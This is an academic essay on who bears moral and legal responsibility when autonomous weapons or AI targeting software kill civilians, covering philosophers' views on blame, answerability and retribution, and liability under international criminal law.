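A person who launches a drone can deserve blame for the deaths it causes even if she did not know which building it would hit. If she knows from the test report that one jammed flight in 20 hits a building, and she launches the drone over a town where she expects jamming, she knows enough to deserve blame. If the reported rate is one in 10,000, and destroying the enemy's tanks will save many lives, most people would call the deaths terrible luck. She has the same control in both cases, and she cannot predict what that particular drone will do in either. The cases differ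 in whether the risk was worth taking, a question about weapons that is older than learning machines.

Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that if autonomous weapons operate within a military hierarchy, responsibility for their actions belongs to their creators and to their military and civilian superiors, not only to the commander. His reason is that the hierarchy distributes decisions among people at different levels and limits what each may do. This view fits the fuel-tank drone, since its developers, procurer and commander each made part of the decision.

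Disasters often result from a combination of failures. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had fallen asleep and left doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the design was unstable. Investigators struggled to say how much responsibility each person bore, but several people clearly bore some. The chapter therefore does not count the disaster as a responsibility gap.

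Schulzke's reply works when the people in the chain each did something wrong, but it does not show that anyone is to blame when everyone behaved reasonably, however many people took part. For example, a developer may have tested the drone properly, a procurement officer may have read the test results, and a commander may have stayed within the limits those results supported.

Assigning duties beforehand can reduce that possibility. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) proposes named accountability roles and hostile audits with secret test questions. Chateigner examines eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025 and concludes that each safeguard addresses a known type of failure but none is enough alone. A named role matters morally as well as administratively because it gives someone a duty to find things out. An officer whose job is to examine the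 jamming tests cannot excuse herself by saying she never saw them.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some civilian deaths, but deny that this is always unjust. They start from how people treat other equipment. Every engineered system has what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be, given its value, the cost of building it better, and who bears the risk. A bridge might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If a 7-ton lorry brings it down, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

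A single failure does not always mean that a product is faulty. If regulators accept that one patient in 1,000 will hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, one hallucinating patient does not prove that the drug is worse than it should be. The manufacturer may owe the patient compensation without deserving blame.

Public authorities would decide how reliably an autonomous weapon must avoid civilians, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the deaths that followed. Even if everyone did their part, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller hold that these deaths would infringe the victims' rights, but that nobody would have acted wrongly.

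One objection is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas the civilians near the fuel tanks never agreed to the drone and seem to gain nothing from it. The attacking army has made its own soldiers safe and left the civilians with the risk. Simpson and Müller test this objection by comparing ways of reducing a risk to 20 million people. Of the options below, the equal cut and the sacrifice come from the philosopher James Lenman, and Simpson and Müller add the unequal cut.

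| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The sacrifice causes fewer deaths than the equal cut, but it multiplies the risk to a million people by five to benefit everyone else. The unequal cut favours some people but makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can be like the unequal cut, because the attackers' soldiers escape the risk entirely and the enemy's civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force. The weapons' distribution of risk is permissible only if the risk to civilians is in fact smaller and is as low as the technology allows.

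This is a good answer to the objection, but its conditions are harder to meet than they look. Cheap drones may lead to more attacks. If an army would make 100 strikes with crewed aircraft and kill civilians in 4% of them, but makes 200 with drones and kills civilians in 3%, the number of strikes that kill civilians rises from 4 to 6, even though each strike is safer. Simpson and Müller's rule would correctly forbid these drones because it compares whole forces rather than single strikes, but no test of the drone itself would reveal the problem.

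Civilians also do not all face the same risk. A drone that looks for large cylinders might spare most of a town but endanger people who live beside a water tank. For them, the drone's arrival would be more like the sacrifice, even if total deaths fell. Simpson and Müller accept Lenman's principle that precautions must aim at the safety of each affected person, so they should not settle for a lower average risk across the town.

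Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), argues that admitting responsibility gaps exist but seeing no problem in them is incoherent, like speaking of a calamity that bothered nobody. If a gap means a harm that calls for blame with nobody to take it, he is right by definition. But Simpson and Müller deny that every civilian death calls for blame, so they have not admitted a gap in that sense. Champagne also calls a robot autonomous only if its particular actions owe nothing to the manufacturer. The developers of the fuel-tank drone chose its training data and its type of target, so it would hardly count as autonomous by his definition. He has suggested elsewhere that a person could accept the blame in advance, but a person can volunteer for blame without deserving it.

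### More people who must answer

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability, not blame. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They can demand an explanation, and he owes them one, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something persists after someone fails to do it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach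 today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, but he can still do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents.

Kiener then adds Carol, who writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, who owns the car and fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but both Carol and Dan must answer for all of it. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, but even someone who contributed little still has that duty. But someone whose faulty backup system never came into operation did not cause the crash and need not answer for it. Responsibility in this sense, like Holmstrom's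 penalties, need not add up to a fixed total.

The developer, the procurer and the commander of the fuel-tank drone would therefore all owe the families an answer, if each had a duty to protect civilians. This gives the families much of what Sparrow said they were entitled to, but no one to blame. Someone who thinks that a wrongful death demands blame will say that Kiener has answered a different question. The number of responsible people also creates a practical difficulty, which Kiener agrees is the real challenge. Parents can find a lorry driver, but families in wartime can seldom question an enemy developer. Even if they could, they might hear from a dozen people who had each done their best and still not learn why the drone hit the building.

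### One gap or several

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems. These problems can arise with ordinary software as well as with systems that learn, and the fuel-tank strike could involve any of them.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the fuel-tank case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone relied on a sound test report, and the drone still went astray |
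| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to those affected | The commander cannot say why the software steered into the building |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The ministry cannot tell parliament how the drone works because the maker keeps the code secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody thought it was their job to ask about jamming |

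Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. If the ministry obtains the code, it can explain the drone to parliament, but nobody becomes more blameworthy. Training officers to ask about jamming may prevent the next strike while the families learn nothing about this one.

Some of the disagreement among philosophers is therefore about which concept of responsibility to use. Sparrow wants someone people can justly punish, whereas Kiener wants someone who owes an answer. Both could be right about the same strike if there is nobody to punish but several people owe answers. One response is to ask what the concept is for and choose the version that best serves that purpose. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would replace the single concept of a responsibility gap with an epistemic responsibility gap, which is a difficulty in identifying who is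 to blame, and a control misalignment, which means that control is not where it ought to be.

Misaligned control describes the fuel-tank drone fairly well. The developers had decided what it would do if it lost its link, although the commander knew far more about the town beneath it. An army could correct that without first deciding whether anyone deserved blame, by letting her choose before launch whether the drone should fly on, turn back or land. Redefining the concept is risky, though, because a philosopher can define away an awkward problem. If the families still have a fair complaint that no official will hear, the new concept is incomplete.

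### Responsibility beyond compliance

*The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) argues that the discussion of responsibility has become too narrow. Governments and researchers ask how to make a system "responsible by design", or how to turn legal requirements into steps in its development. Schwarz accepts that this work matters but objects that it reduces responsibility to technical and legal compliance, when not everything lawful is ethical. The word "responsibility" comes from a Latin verb for pledging, and Schwarz treats it as a relation between people, in which those subjected to force count as humans and not as data points. Schwarz wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) had earlier complained that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" in militaries saturated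 with technology.

Filler similarly distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement, and adds that in war every available choice may do harm that stays on the conscience of whoever made it. A commander who launched the drone lawfully, with good test results and a certificate of compliance, might still feel that she owed something to the dead, as Williams's lorry driver does.

Schwarz is right that a drone can pass every review in a war that should never have started, or make attacks so easy that there are more of them. But an officer who skips the legal duties to verify targets and spare civilians has also failed morally, because those duties have moral content of their own. Whether such weapons will make the future more violent is a question for governments choosing what to build, and answering it does not help a family find out who should be held accountable for a particular strike.

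Sparrow, too, has moved away from relying on responsibility alone. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes more to the case for autonomous targeting in some settings and bases his objection on the respect that combatants owe even their enemies. Simpson and Müller had already answered an early version of this objection. They say that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and that people who once might have thought artillery a dishonourable way to kill have got used to it. That is a reasonable prediction about how people will feel, but a weaker argument about what is right, because people have also got used to things they should have kept objecting to.

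### When a person approves the target

In 2007 Sparrow noted that a version of his problem remains when a human makes the final decision. He described a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is not obvious that the pilot is to blame. Philosophers have written much less about such cases, and *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026), a conference paper, makes the same criticism of the wider debate on decision support.

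The difficulty here is usually knowledge rather than control. An officer who can reject a target controls that strike much more directly than the drone's commander did, so Himmelreich's point about deployment is true but hardly needed. But if the software identifies a house as an ammunition store and she has no other source, she knows only what it shows her. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she had the means and the time to check.

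Her superiors may have more of the relevant knowledge. If her unit approves 100 recommendations a day and testing has shown 10 in 100 to be wrong, the general who set that pace knows that about ten will be wrong, even though none of the officers knows which ten. The general could also have halved the pace to give the officers time to check properly. Schulzke's appeal to the chain of command is strongest in such cases, because someone higher up meets both conditions even when the officer at the screen does not.

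Tolerated risk is a weaker excuse for decision support than for a drone, because an officer is there to catch the software's mistakes. If the software is wrong ten times in 100 and a proper look at the imagery would catch eight of those errors, the procedure should produce only two wrongful approvals. An officer who had time to look and didn't cannot defend the other eight by saying that everyone knew the software was imperfect. Kiener's answerability also gives the families more here, because the officer can explain why she approved that particular house.

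For weapons like the fuel-tank drone, control over deployment and knowledge of the odds usually determine whether the commander deserves blame, and the same test applies to the developers and procurers. If the odds were known, acceptable and honestly reported, it is hard to avoid Simpson and Müller's conclusion that the deaths may be nobody's fault. Several people would still owe the families an explanation.

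Sparrow's argument remains mostly convincing for a weapon that really forms its own aims. In the Jacobin interview, he mentions people imagining something like Claude, Anthropic's AI model, choosing targets. Testers would find it much harder to give a commander reliable odds for such a system, because it could respond to a new situation with a plan they hadn't thought of. But if she knew she had no reliable odds, as she would, and sent it anyway, she would be in nearly the same position as the adult who hands a child a rifle.

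## When a punishment would deter but is not deserved

Suppose the commander in the fuel-tank case did everything right. She read an honest test report, allowed for the jamming, and launched a drone whose risk to civilians was acceptable, but it still killed the people in the building. If her army convicted her anyway, other commanders might take more care or leave their drones on the ground. That possibility gives someone who wants only to prevent deaths a reason to convict her, but anyone who thinks people must deserve their punishment has to let her go.

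Philosophers have long used cases like this against the view that good effects alone can justify punishment. In a well-known version, a sheriff can prevent a riot that would kill many people by hanging a man he knows is innocent. If only the number of deaths counts, he should hang him. Most people think that would be a terrible injustice, and many conclude that the view is false.

A defender of deterrence can reply that punishing innocent people seldom works. Officers have a reason to be careful only if careless officers can expect worse treatment than careful ones. If courts convict 30% of careless officers and no careful ones, and the penalty is 20, taking care lowers an officer's expected penalty by 6. If an angry army convicts 30% of both groups, taking care doesn't lower the expected penalty at all, although officers may still become afraid to launch.

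This reply does not cover strict liability, which encourages care but still punishes careful people who are unlucky. As it persuades more people to take care, careful people make up a larger share of those punished. Suppose there are 1,000 launches, with the earlier 10% chance of disaster if the commander skips the check and 2% if the commander makes it. If 100 commanders skip the check and 900 make it, the first group causes 10 disasters and the second causes 18, so almost two thirds of the people punished took proper care. If the threat of punishment persuades every commander to check, there are still 20 disasters, and everyone punished for them is blameless.

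The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why a society should punish anybody from the question of whom it may punish. He thought that punishment was justified broadly because it reduces crime, but that a society should punish only people who broke the law and could have obeyed it. His reason was largely fairness, since people who know that punishment depends on their own choices can avoid it and plan their lives. Hart accepted that a state might sometimes use strict liability, but he thought the state should recognise that it was sacrificing a principle.

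Accepting Hart's limit does not require accepting full retributivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Retributive Justice* describes retributivists as holding that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongs, that it is good in itself if they do, and that nobody may intentionally punish the innocent or punish wrongdoers disproportionately. A follower of Hart can protect the careful commander from punishment without believing that a guilty commander's suffering would be good in itself.

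### Wanting someone to punish

The public may not care much about Hart's limit after a disaster. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argued that people who suffer harm look for a culpable person to punish, and that robots will cause more harm as they take on more work. A robot cannot deserve punishment, and often its makers won't either, because Danaher thinks retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A large team that could not foresee what its machine would learn may have shown none of these. People will then want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. He wrote about everyday machines such as self-driving cars and set military cases aside, but there is little reason to expect the wish to punish to be weaker after an air strike.

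Compensation does not satisfy this wish. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted individual bankers to suffer, and fining the banks was not enough.

A strict retributivist could deny that a gap exists, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher grants this but worries about what people may do when their wish to punish someone goes unsatisfied. They may blame a scapegoat, perhaps one offered by a company. They may also lose trust in courts that convict nobody, and take revenge themselves. He mentions General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. The verdict strikes many people as unjust because Yamashita's communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

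Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that wanting to punish someone is no evidence that anyone ought to be punished. Following the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, he argues that angry people feel a wrongdoer should suffer regardless of the consequences, but that humans probably evolved this anger because punishment had useful consequences, such as deterrence. People would feel this way whether or not the suffering had value in itself, so the feeling cannot show that it does.

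Kraaijeveld's example comes from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, not Uber, and had different backup drivers and a different manufacturer. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure what motivated the attackers, but the attacks look like scapegoating. He suggests that people train themselves with a plan: if a robot does harm and they can find nobody to blame, they will think that retribution is the wrong response.

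If evolution explains away the feeling that the guilty should suffer, it may also explain away the feeling that the innocent should not, and then the careful commander loses her protection. Hart's argument helps here because it depends on giving people a fair chance to avoid punishment, not on anger at the guilty. Kraaijeveld's plan also has a practical drawback, because nobody knows at the outset that there is no one to blame. An army that had hidden a bad test result would benefit if the bereaved families trained themselves out of their anger before anyone discovered the result.

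### The person nearest the machine

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, points out that finding the people involved does not settle how much blame each should bear. Most of the blame often goes to whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

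One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The stall became so steep that the computer classed the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard.

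French investigators listed several causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The autopilot had also met its certification standard, which required only that it give the pilots a set time to take over. Under that rule, a bad handover would count as a failure by the pilots alone.

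Elish thinks this differs from ordinary scapegoating because the design and the rules push blame towards the operator, whether or not anyone intends it. The operator may also have made mistakes. In the Uber crash, the safety driver was looking down shortly before the impact, and police thought she had probably been streaming a television programme. But the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and declined to rule out charges against the driver.

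The manufacturer took the blame for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported the overdoses, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, so an army has good reason not to name a culprit in the first week.

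An operator who has seconds to approve a target is in a worse position than the pilots. Suppose the earlier software sends her 100 recommendations a day, ten of them wrong. She would catch eight of the errors if she spent two minutes checking each target, but her commander allows her 20 seconds, and she catches one. She therefore approves nine wrongful targets a day. When one of the strikes kills a family, the army charges her and points out that a human approved it.

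The operator does not deserve punishment, and punishing her would prevent very little. She cannot examine the imagery any faster, and if she rejected every target she had no time to check, her commander would probably replace her. Punishing the commander would be more effective, because he could cut the wrongful approvals from nine to two by giving her two minutes per target, which would take less than three extra hours a day. If the army punishes her instead, he learns that someone else will be punished for the pace he sets.

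Devitt (2022) expects societies to punish operators like this one, and calls them "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whose armies put them where they cannot decide well. Devitt too makes blame depend on control and knowledge, so someone who was badly informed is not to blame unless they avoided finding out. An operator who could have asked for more time and never did might therefore deserve some blame. She would certainly deserve it if she had signed a false statement that she had examined each image, though a fair penalty for that would probably be much smaller than one for all the deaths.

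### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody deserves blame for what an autonomous weapon does, perhaps somebody could agree in advance to take the blame. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed such an arrangement, which they call a moral gambit. The people who design, develop or deploy the weapon would accept moral responsibility for whatever it did, knowing that it might do something nobody could predict. They would have to volunteer, so an army could not order them to accept or make acceptance a requirement of a rank.

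Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because otherwise people would be gambling with other people's lives. However, they classify a weapon by its purpose, so a drone meant only to destroy fuel tanks might count as non-lethal even though it could kill everyone in a nearby building. They do require armies to first reduce the risk of unintended deaths as far as possible.

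Their other safeguards mostly concern what the volunteer knows. The army should buy systems people can interpret, assess how predictable they are, and keep records of their development and purchase. Whoever decides to use the weapon should understand both the technology and the place where it will operate, weigh the risks against the benefits, and use it only when necessary. Afterwards, the army needs a way to find mistakes and make amends for them. Auditors should examine the weapons and how the army acquires and deploys them.

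Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind*, doubts that armies would make these safeguards work. He imagines an official, Jay, who accepts responsibility for a weapon that then does serious damage. If Jay faces no consequences, his acceptance achieves little beyond how it makes him feel. Chomanski expects this outcome because of incentives. He cites a 2014 report in which Amnesty International found that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts, that troops had little reason to report one another, and that commanders decided whether a case went to trial even when their own judgement was in question. He does not expect outsiders to make up for this, since voters and politicians know little about military affairs and reporters often depend on officials for access.

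His main example is an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike and then called it a tragic mistake. Two senior commanders recommended punishing nobody, and the defence secretary agreed.

The Kabul case is only suggestive evidence against the gambit. Nobody there had accepted responsibility in advance, and the investigation found no violation of the law, so the case does not show what an army would do with a signed acceptance of responsibility. A signature would at least stop officials from saying that they could not tell who was responsible. But it would not make them act, and Chomanski is right that the people who decide have little reason to.

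Chomanski also thinks the gambit could fail by making people too cautious. In his example, Kay could save lives by deploying a weapon whose ethics audit is not quite finished. She waits, because she would be harshly blamed for acting hastily if she accepted responsibility and something went wrong, while nobody would blame her for the people she might have saved. Chomanski compares her to a supervisor at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s, whose team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

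Chomanski acknowledges that soldiers may be bolder than drug regulators. However, he points out that lawyers writing 20 years after the Srebrenica massacre complained that UN peacekeepers still feared penalties for acting but not for failing to act.

Relying on volunteers creates a further problem, because those who accept responsibility may be the ones who underestimate the risk. Suppose accepting would benefit an officer's career by 1 unit and a failure would harm it by 50, so she accepts if she thinks the chance of failure is below 2%. If the real chance is 3%, officers who estimate it correctly will refuse, and those who think it is 1% will accept. Officers who expect the army to protect them will also accept. Taddeo and Blanchard's insistence on informed volunteers would reduce the number who underestimate the risk, but it would not exclude those who expect protection.

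### What a signature can change

Suppose two officers read the same test report and launch identical drones over the same town. One signed a statement accepting responsibility for anything her drone does, and the other declined to sign. Each drone kills a family. If signing made a person blameworthy, the first officer would deserve more blame than the second for doing the same thing. That seems wrong, and if anything the first officer took the risk more seriously.

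The signature is also evidence that she knew about the risk, so she cannot plead ignorance later. But signing does not make a reasonable risk unreasonable, and she deserves blame for knowingly taking an unreasonable risk whether or not she signed.

Taking responsibility can also create new duties. A man who guarantees his sister's loan must pay if she defaults, even though he did nothing wrong. Similarly, an officer who accepts responsibility could commit herself to explaining the strike to the families and helping to repair the harm. Kiener (2025) develops an account of how taking responsibility could change what people owe, much as a promise does. If the officer then refuses to see the families, she deserves blame for breaking her commitment, though still not for the deaths.

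Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (2023) proposes imputed accountability, which means holding people or institutions to account for acts they may not have committed themselves. Unlike the gambit, it does not depend on volunteers. It is reasonable to require a ministry to explain a strike and pay for the damage on this basis, but imprisoning a blameless official is open to the same objection as the sheriff's hanging.

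A supporter of the gambit might answer that the officer cannot complain about a penalty she agreed to. Her consent does answer part of Hart's worry, because she knew the terms and could have declined them. But a court that convicts her also declares that she did wrong, and her consent cannot make that true. Losing a bonus or a command need not imply wrongdoing, so an army could more fairly make those the agreed penalties. Her consent would also have to be freely given, and it would count for little if officers who declined were never promoted.

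### When one penalty can serve both purposes

A penalty can deter and be deserved when it punishes a choice that the person controlled and knew, or should have known, was wrong. Danaher suggests that announcing the rules in advance would make companies more cautious and fairer targets for blame. That is right if people can obey the rules. Suppose a rule says a commander will go to prison for every civilian her drones kill. Even with plenty of warning, she can be sure of obeying it only by never launching one. She can easily obey a rule against launching a drone in conditions its test record doesn't cover.

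An army can use such rules to change what people deserve in future. Suppose the procurement officer who bought the fuel-tank drone never asked about jamming because nobody had made that her job. Punishing her now would be unfair. But the army could forbid anyone to accept a drone without a jamming test, and give its officers the authority and money to insist on one. An officer who then skipped the test would deserve a penalty, and the threat of that penalty would give her a reason not to skip it.

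The size of the penalty also has to satisfy both purposes. By the earlier formula, the chance of punishment p times its severity S must exceed the benefit b. Let D be the most severe penalty the person deserves. A fair penalty cannot exceed D, so one that is both fair and effective exists only if

p × D > b

Suppose the earlier commander, who would gain 2 from an unlawful strike, would deserve a penalty of up to 20 for it. When she picks the target herself, her chance of punishment is 0.15, and any penalty from about 14 to 20 is both fair and enough to deter her. Once delegation has cut that chance to 0.05, deterring her takes a penalty of more than 40, over twice the most she would deserve. The state can then deter her with a fair penalty only if it raises her chance of punishment above 0.1. Better records might do that, and would also make a court less likely to convict the wrong person.

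## Who can be held liable under existing law

A penalty can deter or do justice only if somebody has the legal power to impose it. After the fuel-tank strike, a prosecutor might charge the commander, the people who built and tested the drone, or their superiors. The families might seek compensation from the state or the companies that supplied the drone. Each route has its own legal test, so facts that satisfy one may be useless for another.

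### What the commander must have intended

Causing a death in war is not in itself a crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing an attack from being legally responsible for it, which also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Courts differ over which of these mental states is enough.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), judges may convict only someone who acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as the deaths in the building, the commander must have meant to cause it or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read those words to mean something close to certainty, so knowing that the drone might hit a building is not enough.

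The definitions of particular crimes narrow this further. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but the commander was aiming at fuel tanks, and Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that such crimes require direct intent. Another is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To convict her, a prosecutor would have to prove she knew both that civilians would die and that the harm would be clearly excessive.

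Additional Protocol I, the 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets a lower bar. Article 85 makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes the ICRC's commentary, which counts recklessness as wilful. A reckless person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. A negligent person does not have the consequences in mind and so does not act wilfully. The commentary adds, however, that failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment.

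The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in 2000, when it held in the trial of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić that recklessness was enough for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. In 2003 it applied that reading to attacks on civilians when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo.

If the commander expects jamming and has read a test report that gives the rate at which jammed drones hit occupied buildings, the crimes she can be convicted of depend heavily on that rate.

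| Rate in the report | Did she know it would happen (ICC)? | Did she recklessly accept the risk (Yugoslavia tribunal)? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No | Probably not, since most weapons carry some such risk |
| 1 in 20 | No | Quite possibly, especially if she had a safer weapon |
| 19 in 20 | Arguably | Yes |

Few armies would buy a drone that strayed 19 times in 20, so most real cases will fall in the upper rows, where the ICC's test is not met. Schmitt (2013), a military lawyer, gives an example from the bottom row, in which an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed.

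The ICC's test can also give oddly different results for the same total risk to civilians. If the commander launches 100 drones, each with a 5% chance of hitting an occupied building, the chance that at least one does is about 99.4%. If she launches them all on one order, a prosecutor could argue that she was practically certain of hitting a building. If she launches one a day, she is never more than 5% sure of hitting one that day, and, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack.

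An officer who approves the software's recommendations can think each target is probably right, but the general who sets her pace knows that some of them will be wrong. A prosecutor would therefore find it easier to prove knowledge against the general, but would still have to show that his conduct fits one of the listed crimes.

### Honest mistakes

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, stresses how much harm soldiers can already cause without criminal liability under ordinary law. A soldier who fires on a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, has committed no war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. A soldier also commits no war crime if he fires a rocket at an ammunition depot when only a few civilians are there and dozens more arrive while the rocket is in the air.

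German prosecutors handled a similar case that involved no AI. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The bombs killed around 100 people, many of them civilians. The prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed only insurgents were there.

For crimes that require knowledge, the rule on mistakes gives officers a small reason not to find out how often targeting software makes errors. An officer who reads the test report learns the error rate and can no longer say she was unaware of the risk. An army can remove that reason by making it a disciplinary offence to launch without reading the report, since it is much easier to prove that an officer didn't read the report than to prove what she believed.

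Heller argues that operators will find it harder to plead ignorance as errors accumulate. An operator who knows that a weapon has behaved unpredictably before, especially in a way that violated the law of war, can hardly claim surprise when it does so again. This argument is persuasive where recklessness is enough for liability. It helps less at the ICC, which requires awareness that the harm is nearly certain, because two strange flights out of 500 show only that a third is possible.

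### Developers and testers

Human Rights Watch feared that with so many people involved, each could pass the blame to another. Heller replies that having many people involved may make a conviction easier, because only one of them needs to have known. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated the weapon didn't know it couldn't tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

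The programmer may not be liable for aiding a crime. The officer in the example committed no crime, so it is unclear whose crime the programmer aided. The Rome Statute also requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and the programmer probably just wanted to deliver the software on time. The statute does allow a court to convict someone who commits a crime through another person who is innocent. That would cover a programmer who secretly set a weapon to attack policemen, but not one who kept quiet about a flaw and hoped it would do no harm.

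An international court would also struggle to convict the tester who hid the fuel-tank drone's bad result, even though he may deserve most of the blame for the deaths. A national court might find it easier to convict him of fraud or manslaughter, since neither charge depends on the commander having committed a war crime.

People who deliberately program a weapon to commit crimes are easier to convict. Schmitt points out that somebody has to decide how to program the weapon, and that a person who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them. Heller adds that the system would probably keep a trace of the order or the code.

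### Superiors and the missing crime

Article 28 of the Rome Statute lets the ICC convict a commander who neither ordered a crime nor took part in it. Forces under his effective command and control must have committed the crime, and he must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to. He must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps in his power to prevent, punish or report it. The knowledge requirement is harder to meet for civilian superiors, such as a company's managers, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

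"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it could cover a general who ignored complaints about straying drones, but only if there was a crime he failed to prevent. A drone cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions. The commander who launched it did not commit one either if she lacked the intent or knowledge that Article 30 requires. In most accidents nobody below the general committed a war crime, so he cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

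Crootof finds two further difficulties. Effective control includes the power to punish, and nobody can punish a drone. It is also unclear what would put a general on notice. The Yugoslavia tribunal required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and Crootof, following Human Rights Watch, asks whether one robot's unlawful act would count as a warning about every robot of the same model. It surely should for drones that run identical software. If one mistakes a roof for a tank, the others probably will too, whereas one soldier's brutality is little evidence of how the rest of the battalion will behave.

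The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) nevertheless presents Article 28's doctrine as a way to close the gap without a new treaty. In its reading, commanders are liable if they should have known that a system under their control was likely to commit violations. That would be a sensible rule, but it replaces the subordinate's crime with the machine's error, and the paper concedes that the doctrine was meant for human hierarchies. States would probably have to change the law to adopt this rule.

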